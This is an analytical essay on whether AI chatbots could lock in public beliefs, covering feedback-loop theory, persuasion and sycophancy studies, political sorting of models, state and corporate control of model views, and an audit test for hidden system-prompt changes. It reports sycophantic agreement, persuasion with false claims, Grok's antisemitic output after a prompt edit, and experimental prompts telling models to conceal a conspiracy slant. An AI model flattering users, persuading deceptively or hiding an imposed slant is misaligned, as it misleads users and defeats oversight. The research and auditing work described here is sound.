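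Sycophancy also depends on the user having a view to agree with. A student who asks about a war she has never heard of gives the model few clues about what she would like to hear, and probably gets its default answer. The same model could then reinforce adults' existing opinions while giving young people similar initial views. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens, though it would matter a good deal to a warning about future generations.

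### When a conversation loosens a belief

Conversations with models can also weaken beliefs that seemed fixed. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024) reports a reduction that lasted through two months of follow-up. Conspiracy theories are a hard test because believers can often explain away contrary evidence as part of the plot. If facts can change even these beliefs, a chatbot that patiently responds to a person's particular reasons might keep many other beliefs open to revision.

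Costello and other colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can use the same method to effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories. The two results suggest that the technology does not inherently free people from false beliefs. They are still evidence against lock-in in individuals, because a short conversation could still change people's beliefs in either direction. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes a similar result for elections, where chatbots swayed voters in both directions and in many cases moved opponents by 10 points or more.

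A model may also help people disagree better without changing what they think. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages to one person in a divisive online political conversation. That person could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express and advocate their views. Neither side's policy positions changed. This is close to the opposite of what OpenAI feared, since people became more willing to have their beliefs challenged.

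*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes a system for larger groups. It is known as the Habermas machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free public discussion can make decisions legitimate. Common ground is useful when a group has to decide something together, but it can weaken contestation. A minority that accepts a compromise may stop making its case, and if one system helped to draft compromises for many groups, what it presents as a reasonable middle position could become widespread. The risk is smaller if the system also records the minority's remaining objections.

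Researchers designed these tools for a purpose, but an everyday assistant might do some of the same good by accident, for instance by telling people things they didn't know. Luettgau and colleagues concluded that conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as searching the Internet. That is encouraging, but search has the advantage of showing a reader more than one publisher.

### Correction or entrenchment

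If models move people towards what experts believe, the change could be what education is meant to achieve, or it could be the first stage of the lock-in the system card describes. Beliefs would move in the same direction in both cases, so the direction alone can't show which is happening.

Hewitt and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by judging the process instead of the conclusion. Their standard was the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing materials, discusses an issue in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and then answers the same questions as at the start. They compared how opinions on 65 proposals changed in four such polls and after conversations with models. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the conversations too, and the control group showed no such pattern. The researchers concluded that the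 models' influence was broadly desirable.

The result is reassuring about the direction of influence, but less so about the process, which was meant to matter most. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model could produce the same changes by a very different route. The deliberative polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, while the conversations with models left it almost unchanged. Half of the topics concerned how chatbots should behave, and people may have reason to be wary of a chatbot's guidance on that subject.

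More fundamentally, the people in these conversations were bad at telling whether what they heard was true. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the listener felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people felt they had learned as much from them. A person who moves towards expert opinion in such a conversation is therefore lucky, because they would probably have moved the other way if the model had been wrong.

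Experts are sometimes wrong too. For much of the twentieth century, most doctors attributed stomach ulcers to stress and excess acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most of them. A chatbot in 1980 would have moved its users towards the medical consensus, which would have counted as correction at the time. It would have done lasting damage only if it had also made Marshall and Warren less likely to pursue their idea, or made other doctors less willing to listen to them.

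A better test is whether people can still find out that they were wrong. They are better able to do so when an answer includes its evidence, the main objection and who disagrees than when it only states a confident conclusion, even if both answers are correct. The experiments are somewhat reassuring, because opinions that a model had changed mostly drifted back, and another conversation could presumably change them again. A later chatbot could have told its users about the bacterium, but only if somebody had discovered it and the discovery had reached the model's training text.

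## How users' beliefs return to the model

When a model changes people's beliefs, those beliefs can enter a later model's training through the text people publish, the conversations a developer collects, and the ratings used to teach a model which answers people prefer.

### Text that people publish

Developers take much of their pretraining text from the public web, and language models now write a good deal of it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated how much by sampling 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They used software that recognises patterns typical of machine-written prose. Because it flags some human writing and misses some machine writing, they estimated its error rates, partly from pages captured before 2022, when there was almost no machine-written text, and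 corrected their totals. They concluded that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or revised. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then.

Much of this machine-written text is on sites that few others link to. It appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, and on 11.6% of pages on the few hundred most central sites, such as Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. The less connected sites also have most of the web's pages, so they accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth. A developer who favours well-linked sites when choosing training text would take in less machine-written text than the overall figure suggests.

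The 24% figure is also a poor measure of how many opinions return to models. One of the sites in the least connected groups belongs to a dog-walking service in Louisville. If its owner asked a chatbot to polish the page, the page would count toward the 24% without adding any political opinions to a later model's training data. But if a woman changes her mind after talking with a chatbot and then writes an essay without help, she passes on the chatbot's influence and no detector can find it. Visokay and colleagues measured the return of models' wording, not the return of beliefs that models have changed. They make the modest claim that earlier models increasingly shape "the conventions, style, and norms of newer ones".

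Text generated by models can degrade later models trained on it, even if it changes nobody's mind. Researchers call this "model collapse", and Qiu and colleagues cite work on it by Shumailov and colleagues (2024). Repeated copying can lose information. If 1% of the texts on a subject express a minority view, and a model learns from 100 of them chosen at random, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 contains the view. In that case, the model will probably never express it, and a successor trained only on that model's output has no way to recover it. Real training sets are vastly larger, so a view found in 1% of texts would survive much longer, but chance losses would still affect the rarest material most.

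The loss is permanent only if no other text enters the training data, and at present a great deal does, since about three-quarters of pages contain no detectable model-generated text. Model collapse also differs from ideological lock-in, because chatbots could get worse while a society kept all its disagreements. People might then stop consulting the chatbots, whereas lock-in requires a model that people continue to find useful.

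### Conversations and ratings

Conversations with users are a more direct source of data for a developer. OpenAI drew its main dataset for steering GPT-4's refusals from production traffic, with users' consent. Users' questions could affect which subjects the model was trained on, but a written rubric determined which answers were rewarded, so there was little room for users' opinions to influence the model this way.

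Users' beliefs could influence the model more when users flagged ChatGPT's answers as false, because a flag expresses the user's own judgement. If an earlier model had misinformed many people, some of them would have flagged correct answers as false. OpenAI also had people label additional comparisons and combined these with the flagged data, which may have removed some of these mistakes.

Users' beliefs probably return to the model most easily through ratings, because a rating records what somebody prefers. A rater who has consulted chatbots for years brings opinions that chatbots have partly formed. Qiu and colleagues point out that current training methods treat human feedback as something the model cannot influence. A developer who assumes this will count the rater's approval as independent evidence that an answer is good, when that approval may partly result from an earlier answer.

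Through ratings, models also pick up beliefs that users held before they spoke to a chatbot. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, which found that sycophantic answers increased users' trust in a model and their preference for it. If a developer trains a model towards the answers that users prefer, the training rewards agreement. Users then hear their own beliefs repeated by what looks like an outside source.

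### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which Qiu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, models this confusion about sources mathematically. N agents, a chatbot and its N − 1 users, all try to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each agent makes a new measurement, which is right on average but has a random error. An agent that relied only on its own measurements would therefore get closer to the truth over time.

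The agents also learn from one another. Each user reads the chatbot's latest estimate, and the chatbot reads every user's, but users do not communicate with each other. Each agent combines what it has read with its own measurements, giving more weight to the more precise information. Precision is a statistical measure of confidence, and ten equally good measurements together have ten times the precision of one.

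Trust determines how much of another agent's stated precision to accept. Users trust the chatbot to the extent λ₂ (lambda two), and the chatbot's training trusts each user to the extent λ₁. A value of 1 means accepting the stated precision in full, and 0.1 means counting only a tenth of it. The rules for updating confidence are then:

chatbot's new confidence = its own evidence + (N − 1) × λ₁ × one user's confidence

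user's new confidence = her own evidence + λ₂ × the chatbot's confidence

Each agent shares its combined estimate rather than its raw measurements. The chatbot's answer to a user therefore already includes what she reported earlier, but she treats it as an independent source and counts her own evidence twice. She then reports a more confident estimate, which the chatbot combines with its own and passes on to everyone. This can happen without anyone lying or being biased, as long as the agents don't know where the information came from.

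Each time evidence travels from the users to the chatbot and back, its weight is multiplied by (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂. If this product is at most 1, recycled evidence does not grow exponentially, new measurements eventually outweigh it, and everyone's beliefs converge on the truth. If the product is greater than 1, recycled evidence grows exponentially while genuine evidence grows only in proportion to time. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has zero probability of converging on the truth.

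Suppose there are 100 users and a chatbot, so N = 101. If trust is 0.10 in each direction, the product is 100 × 0.10 × 0.10, or exactly 1, and the group still finds the truth. If trust is 0.11, the product is 1.21. Evidence takes two rounds to pass from the users to the chatbot and back, so its weight grows each round by a factor of 1.1, the square root of 1.21. After 100 rounds, the first evidence to circulate weighs about 13,800 times as much as it did at first (1.1 to the power 100), while the evidence each user has gathered herself has grown only 100-fold.

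By then each user is as confident as if she had seen about 830,000 measurements, although the whole group has made only 10,100. One more measurement, however good, will hardly affect her belief.

### How much the theorem establishes

The theorem proves that the group misses the truth, but not that it misses by much. In the example above, the final belief depends mostly on the first twenty or so rounds, which contain about 2,000 measurements. Their random errors largely cancel out, so the group's error would typically be only two or three per cent of the error in a single measurement. That would be accurate enough for most purposes.

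The false confidence should worry us more. Suppose the early measurements were all wrong in the same direction, perhaps because everyone had learned from the same faulty textbook, and the later ones were sound. Users who relied on their own measurements would eventually recover, but users inside the loop would not, because they would have counted the faulty evidence thousands of times before the better evidence arrived. This case is closer to OpenAI's warning than the theorem is, since OpenAI was concerned with a society's ability to correct its beliefs.

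The low threshold also depends on the chatbot becoming more confident as it gains users. With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 in each direction would be enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the condition does not automatically hold for very large groups, because people give each member of a large group less weight, and they note that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private discussion with five friends. If a chatbot's training instead divided a total trust of 1 equally among its users, then (N − 1) × λ₁ would equal 1 for any number of users. The loop would then grow only if λ₂ were greater than 1, that is, if users gave the chatbot's estimate more weight than its stated confidence justified. That is possible, but it is a much stronger assumption than trust of 0.11.

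The main result assumes that trust never changes. An extension in the appendix lets trust differ between users and vary slowly over time, as long as combined trust stays above the threshold. Neither version covers users who realise that the chatbot is repeating what they told it. If enough of them began to discount its answers, trust would fall below the threshold and new evidence could regain its influence.

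Real users do get some clues, such as news reports about sycophancy, and unlike the users in the theory, they can talk to one another. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking, and anything a language model learns independently of people, would work against lock-in, but they leave open how strong these effects are compared with the loop. It is also unclear how well the mathematics applies to values. Measurements can show that a group is wrong about a number, but there is no agreed way to test whether a moral belief is true.

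### What happens when beliefs are averages

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which everyone starts with one piece of noisy information and receives no more. From then on, each person's belief is an average of the beliefs of the people they listen to and the output of an AI system. The system's output is itself an average of its previous output and the population's current beliefs. Because beliefs and outputs are all averages, confidence cannot grow without limit as it does in Qiu and colleagues' theory. Everybody eventually reaches the same belief, and the paper examines how far it lies from the plain average of what people knew at the start, which is the best estimate available to them.

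Whether an AI system trained on its users' beliefs improves those beliefs depends on how quickly it updates. In a society with a majority and a minority, where people mostly listen to members of their own group, the majority's views already get too much weight because its members keep repeating them to one another. A system that updates quickly takes in these distorted beliefs, feeds them back, and then learns from beliefs it has just helped to distort. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when updating is too fast, essentially no single way of weighting the training data improves on having no AI system across a range of societies with different social networks and levels of AI use. When updating is slow enough, some weightings do help in all of them.

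This supports the suspicion that frequent retraining could strengthen the feedback loop even as it brings a model up to date. Giving the minority more weight in the training data can help when the two groups are moderately separate, but when they hardly listen to each other, the feedback amplifies the correction into a new distortion.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that local systems, each trained on the people who know most about a particular topic, improved learning in every setting they considered. Replacing them with a single global system made beliefs less accurate on at least one topic. This supports having many sources, but the result is a theorem about simplified societies. It does not show whether companies now retrain their models too quickly, because nobody has measured the relevant speeds.

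### A simulated debate

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop using opinions expressed in ordinary language. They created 100 agents, each played by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, and gave them opinions on four topics from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views. The topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", also played by GPT-4.1-Nano, and then updated their opinions. The agents were told to treat the authority as an expert, but it took its opinions from them.

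Another model scored each opinion from 0 to 1, where 0 and 1 were the two extreme positions. On each of the four topics, the agents converged on a score near 0.1 or 0.9. On the question about Ginsburg, they began in two opposing camps with an average of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. The researchers report that opinions consistently moved towards the extremes across eight runs.

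The instructions probably explain some of it. The agents had to report their opinions in fewer than ten words, take an "unambiguous stance", and avoid saying that the issue was complex. This would have made it hard for an agent that started near the middle to stay there. The authority had to choose an opinion already in the group, which made it difficult to propose a compromise.

The agents were also copies of a single model, so their opinions may have moved together because they shared its leanings, and they received no new evidence from the outside world that could have countered the shift. The simulation shows that consulting an authority that only repeats the group's opinions can eliminate disagreement. It is weak evidence about how people would behave, and even weaker evidence that they would end up at an extreme.

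### A year of ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. It contains 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. They reasoned that if the feedback loop is real, users' messages should become less varied over time, and the decline should speed up whenever the site switched to a version of GPT trained on newer human data.

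To measure variety, they used a language model to extract the concepts mentioned in each conversation, and arranged more than five million of them in a tree. Closely related concepts sit on the same small branch, while unrelated ones connect only near the trunk. Their main measure is how much of the tree typically lies between two concepts from users' messages. It is 0 if all the concepts are identical and 1 if they are all unrelated. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion, which the researchers call "value-laden".

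Results for the first prediction were mixed. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both models. The researchers suggested that some specialised tasks had moved from one model to the other, but doubted that this could explain the large difference in value-laden concepts.

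The evidence for the second prediction was stronger. The researchers compared the trend in diversity just before and after each of three version changes, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend suggests that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three changes. The evidence was weakest for the last GPT-3.5 update, where only two of six ways of measuring diversity showed a significant fall and one pointed towards a rise (p = 0.06).

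These bends could result from a change in who was using the site, so Qiu and colleagues also followed individuals among the most active 1% of users. After allowing for time, language and other differences, they found that version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six measures. The association was statistically significant on two measures but not quite on the main one (p = 0.07), meaning that if version changes had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 7% of the time.

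Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the measure tracks how varied people's topics are rather than how much their beliefs differ. A thousand people evenly split over abortion would score as uniform, because their messages would contain many of the same concepts. A thousand people applying one ideology to different subjects would score as diverse. The score could therefore fall while disagreement grew, or the reverse.

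A new version may also change what people ask because it is better at some tasks, refuses different requests or writes in a different style, none of which involves the loop. These changes arrive on the same day as whatever the model has learned from newer human data, so a bend in the trend does not show which of them caused it. The researchers also did not test whether the new versions' answers had moved towards opinions that users had expressed earlier, which would be the most direct sign of a loop. They assumed that the conversations in WildChat resembled those that OpenAI might have used for training.

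Qiu and colleagues describe their findings as early-stage evidence and say they do not know why diversity drops when a new version appears. They recommend randomised experiments, which companies with their own chatbots are best placed to run. Outside researchers could try something similar with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users but not others.

### From people to a machine and on to other people

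Laboratory experiments have come closer to showing how a bias can grow as it passes between people and machines. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot reported several in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in December 2024. One experiment began with 50 participants judging, without help from a machine, whether groups of faces were more sad or more happy. They answered "more sad" 53% of the time, although exactly half the groups were.

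The researchers then trained an image-recognition system on these 5,000 judgements. It labelled 65% of new groups "more sad", a much larger bias than in the judgements it was trained on. A second set of participants then judged 300 groups of faces, seeing the system's answer each time after giving their own. Before seeing any of the system's answers, they had chosen "more sad" 50% of the time. By the last part of the experiment, they were choosing it 61% of the time. These were the answers they gave before seeing the system's answer for each group, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying individual answers.

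The system exaggerated the bias because people's judgements were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3% bias added, it reproduced a bias of 3%, but when they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time. If the faces offer no clue to the label, a system rewarded for accurate prediction does best by always choosing the more common label, which is right 53% of the time. For a similar reason, training on human preferences can lead a model to give an answer almost every time when only a small majority prefers it. The exaggeration may therefore be greatest where people's judgements are least consistent, which probably includes many moral and political questions.

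People did not amplify the bias in the same way. When human participants took the system's place and learned from the first group's judgements, they chose "more sad" 55% of the time, and people who then saw these replacements' answers did not become measurably more biased. The system also had less influence on participants who thought it was another person. They ended up choosing "more sad" 55% of the time, compared with 61% for those who knew it was an AI system.

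Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used program that generates images from text. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32% of the time before viewing some of these images and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such change.

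In another experiment, participants estimated what share of a group of dots was moving to the right, with help from an algorithm that was either accurate or biased. Those who worked with the accurate algorithm became more accurate, even in estimates they made before seeing its answer, so this kind of loop can spread good judgement as well as bad. But participants underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them. This makes it more plausible that, at least for a while, users do not discount the chatbot's echo, as Qiu and colleagues assume.

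In these experiments, Glickman and Sharot followed the bias through one cycle but didn't train a new system on the judgements of the people the first system had influenced. Those people ended up less biased than the system, at 61% against 65%, so we don't know whether the bias would have grown or levelled off in another round. The researchers also didn't test how long the effect lasted.

### One shared loop or several

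Most accounts of the loop assume that everyone uses the same model or that all models learn from the same public. If people with different politics choose different chatbots, and each company trains its chatbot on its own users' feedback, the loop could make the models diverge politically. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "centrifugal alignment spiral" and tests parts of it.

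Törnberg and colleagues began with an earlier experiment in which people chose between AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when they were paid for accurate answers. To test how such sorting could affect a model, the researchers trained two copies of each of three open-weight models. One copy learned from simulated feedback in which 90% of the raters were Democrats and 10% were Republicans, and the other learned from feedback with those proportions reversed. The simulated raters' preferences came from real survey answers.

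The researchers then asked both copies 160 survey questions that had not appeared in training and on which the two parties' supporters differ widely. The copies gave different answers to 41% of the questions for a small Qwen model, 21% for GPT-OSS and 12% for Mistral. The study did not compare two copies trained on the same mixture of feedback, so some of these differences may be due to chance variation in training. Chance is less likely to explain their direction, because in all five runs for each model, the copy with mostly Democratic raters gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

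Feedback on one subject could also affect a model's answers on another. When the researchers removed every question about a subject such as economic policy from the training data, the two Qwen copies still differed politically on that subject. The effect was less consistent in the other two models. If this effect occurs in commercial systems, a developer could not keep users' politics out of a model just by excluding the most divisive subjects from its feedback data.

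This is good evidence that ratings can carry political opinions into a model, even on questions that nobody rated. The size of the effect is less informative, because a 90 to 10 split is far more extreme than the researchers claim for today's users, and weaker training reduced the share of different answers to between 3% and 4% for the two models they tested this way. The raters were also simulated, and no chatbot had influenced their opinions. Törnberg and colleagues studied repeated rounds of choice and training in a computer simulation, where models attracted politically different users, learned from them and diverged further. They present this as a possibility rather than a forecast, because companies can balance or filter the feedback they use.

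A loop may also narrow more slowly when people take part than when it consists only of machines. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks of participants revised one another's stories. AI-only networks lost diversity, while mixed networks of people and AI systems balanced creativity and diversity better. The paper also cites preliminary evidence from Gaubert and colleagues that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed networks. Simulations in which language models play every person, like Qiu and colleagues' debate, may therefore exaggerate how fast views converge.

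A company could prevent its models from splitting along party lines by pooling feedback from all users. In a smaller test with a single model family, Törnberg and colleagues found that copies of the model differed on 32% of questions when each received its own feedback, and on 4% when all received feedback from the whole population. Pooling would help preserve a common basis for political discussion, but models serving different groups would then give nearly the same answers, creating the conditions for one feedback loop shared by all users in place of several separate ones.

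## When companies or governments set the views on purpose

A company or government that controls a widely used model can keep a view in place without any feedback loop by giving each new version the same instructions. This can work even if the public knows about the slant, as long as people have few other places to ask. The view then lasts while the controller remains in control and wants to keep it.

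### Points of control

In *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that the methods for making models safe work equally well for other purposes. Training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from describing a massacre. They distinguish censorship, which withholds information, from manipulation, which distorts it, often without the user noticing.

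A developer can intervene at several points. One is the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, which the user usually can't see. The first four rows of this table follow Ball and Hackemann's assessment, and the last adds the power of a state or a large customer.

| Point of control | What a controller can do | What it takes | How deep the change goes |
|---|---|---|---|
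| Pretraining data | Remove or add text on a subject | Very high computing costs and a lot of expertise | Fundamental, because the model never learns what is missing |
| Raters and written guidelines | Choose the raters, tell them what to prefer, or write principles for the model to follow | Access to the model's parameters and moderate to high costs | Persistent, though further training can undo it |
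| System prompt | Add instructions to every conversation | Almost no money or expertise | Superficial and easy to reverse |
| Output filter | Block or replace an answer | Moderate resources once the filter exists | Superficial, because the model itself stays the same |
| Market access | Refuse a licence or a contract | Legal authority or buying power | Depends on how the company complies |

The cheapest methods are also the easiest to reverse. Changing the pretraining data is expensive, but its effects last longer and can reach models that the controller doesn't own. Ball and Hackemann cite research in which Western models gave censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government had influenced so much of the available text.

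They also suggest that a company selling worldwide may apply the strictest government's rules to all its users to save the cost of training a version for each country. This is possible, but their precedent doesn't show it, because Google agreed to censor search results in China on a separate Chinese site. A company can also use system prompts and filters to give each country different answers cheaply.

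### China's "core socialist values"

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has rules for generative AI services that took effect in August 2023. They require generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and prohibit output that incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms the nation's image. Writing in 2026, Ball and Hackemann treated these rules as current.

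Press reports of how companies comply cover nearly every row of the table. Companies filter text with problematic keywords out of their training data. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has worked on a "mainstream values corpus" of text that party leaders consider safe for training. The regulator reportedly requires each company to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model's answers are safe, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the questions it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the party.

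Output filters block some answers that training doesn't prevent. *Financial Times* journalists watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. The model could evidently still produce the criticism, so a filter did at least some of the censoring.

Ball and Hackemann also cite several tests in which DeepSeek's chatbot and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and promoted the party's positions on Taiwan and relations with the United States. A fluent, one-sided account of Taiwan is probably more effective at changing users' minds than a refusal, because users can tell from a refusal that the subject is forbidden. However, the rules do not seem to have produced an equally strong slant on every subject. In Bladon and Bent's test of conflicts between countries, only one of the four Chinese models clearly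 favoured China.

Of the cases here, China comes closest to the conditions for lock-in, because the state can influence the training text, the tests and the filters, and Western models are not available there. Ball and Hackemann also mention reports of governments in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran trying to make models conform to official positions.

### The American order against "woke AI"

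In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, prohibits them from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

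Some of the faults the order lists are real problems for anyone who wants accurate answers. For example, one system had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in its pictures. The truth-seeking principle would cover these faults without mentioning ideology. The neutrality principle names only one ideology as a dogma, and that wording favors one side in a political dispute.

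The neutrality principle is also narrow. It prohibits developers from "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments, so it does not cover an unintended slant that a model picks up from web text. Developers may encode such judgments on purpose if users ask for them or can readily see them, and can show this by disclosing the system prompt or other documents.

The order applies only to what the government buys, and it advises the government to be hesitant about regulating models in the private market. But at the signing, Trump encouraged all American companies to join him in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

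In December, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". He told agencies to obtain from every vendor an acceptable use policy, a system card or similar document, user instructions, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, bias test results, and information about any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

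Critics doubt that these documents can establish whether a model is neutral. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors evaluate their own models and receive the complaints about them, and that agencies must amend existing contracts only where practicable. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and similar instructions and found contradictory claims about how reliably models follow them. A prompt that tells a model to be impartial is therefore evidence of what the developer wanted, but someone still has to test the model's answers. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models does more to support such testing, since it provides for evaluators to receive the system prompt.

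Federal agencies have since applied the order in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, drafted its own clause in March 2026 and revised it twice. In the final version, the GSA asks contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the GSA dropped an earlier ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. But the GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

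The Defense Department followed the order more closely. It issued guidance with standard contract language based on both principles, as Harper (2026) reported on 23 October in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an AI answer that appears to violate the principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

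Because these terms are vague, officials have some room to press a company about its model's views. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC, and its coalition partners raised this objection to an earlier GSA draft. After the final version appeared, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that she still didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left less opportunity for political misuse, though an official could still try to coerce a vendor.

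The government has shown it is willing to exclude a major developer, though for a different reason. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), the GSA removed Anthropic from its contract programmes after the president and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was over how the government could use Anthropic's models, including the government's demand to be free to use them for any lawful purpose.

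The American rules are much weaker than China's as a means of control. A company can refuse the contract and still sell to everyone else, and a later president can revoke the order. Their effect on the public is harder to judge, because outsiders rarely know whether a company has changed the model everyone uses or only a version for the government.

### Grok

A company's owner can change its model's answers without needing a law. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, on subjects including birth rates, left-wing violence and non-binary gender. Ball and Hackemann report that Grok's tone changed soon afterwards, apparently because of edits to its system prompt. One edit added an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", and Grok then produced antisemitic answers, praise for Hitler and denials of the Holocaust's death toll.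 If xAI wanted only a blunter chatbot, this was a serious failure of control. A few words in a system prompt can change a model's answers to millions of people, but the person who writes them may not be able to predict how.

In May 2025, Grok also began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. Ball and Hackemann describe this as a deliberate change to promote Musk's politics. According to news reports cited in *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025), xAI said the change was unauthorised and violated its core values. *The New York Times* attributed it to an employee. xAI never released the altered prompt, so outsiders can't check either account. Even by xAI's account, one person was able to insert a political claim into conversations with the public.

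xAI did publish the system prompt for its next model, Grok 4. This lets people look for political instructions, but not for the effects of training data or raters.

Grok was still widely used in the federal government in March 2026, when Hickok wrote that it was available on a Defense Department platform with more than three million users. xAI had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, at 42 cents per agency. Hickok is a party to the dispute, since her organisation had joined others in warning the government that Grok broke the neutrality order. She found that officials had not acted on such evidence. They may just have been slow, but if a government enforces a neutrality rule only against views it dislikes, the rule becomes another way to choose a model's views.

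### Detecting a change from outside

Kröger and Barkett tested a way to detect a hidden change without the company's help. They adapted a statistical method that Levin and colleagues had designed to find out whether one service was secretly using another's system prompt. It needs only the chatbot's answers and has four steps:

1. The auditor writes general questions on a sensitive topic. Kröger and Barkett asked GPT-4o to suggest five for each experiment.
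2. The auditor puts each question to the chatbot several times, keeps the answers, and does the same again later.
3. Software turns every answer into an embedding, averages the old answers and the new ones, and measures how similar the two averages are.
4. The software then mixes the old and new answers to each question, divides them at random into two equal groups, and measures the similarity again. It repeats this many times.

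If the chatbot has not changed, the old and new answers should be about as similar as two groups made by dividing all the answers at random. If fewer than 5% of these random divisions produce groups as different as the real ones, the auditor concludes that something has changed.

Kröger and Barkett tried this on GPT-4o, a smaller version of it, and Claude Sonnet 4, using system prompts that gave the model a religious outlook or a belief in a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that Barack Obama had planted a spy in Trump's 2016 campaign. The prompts told the model not to mention the theory, and the auditors asked about politics in general. The researchers also added a conservative Christian outlook to Grok 4's published prompt. Across all the experiments, the test missed 10 of 454 altered cases and raised 5 false alarms in 196 unaltered ones. It made no errors on Grok 4, but that result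 is weaker evidence because every altered Grok case used the same new prompt.

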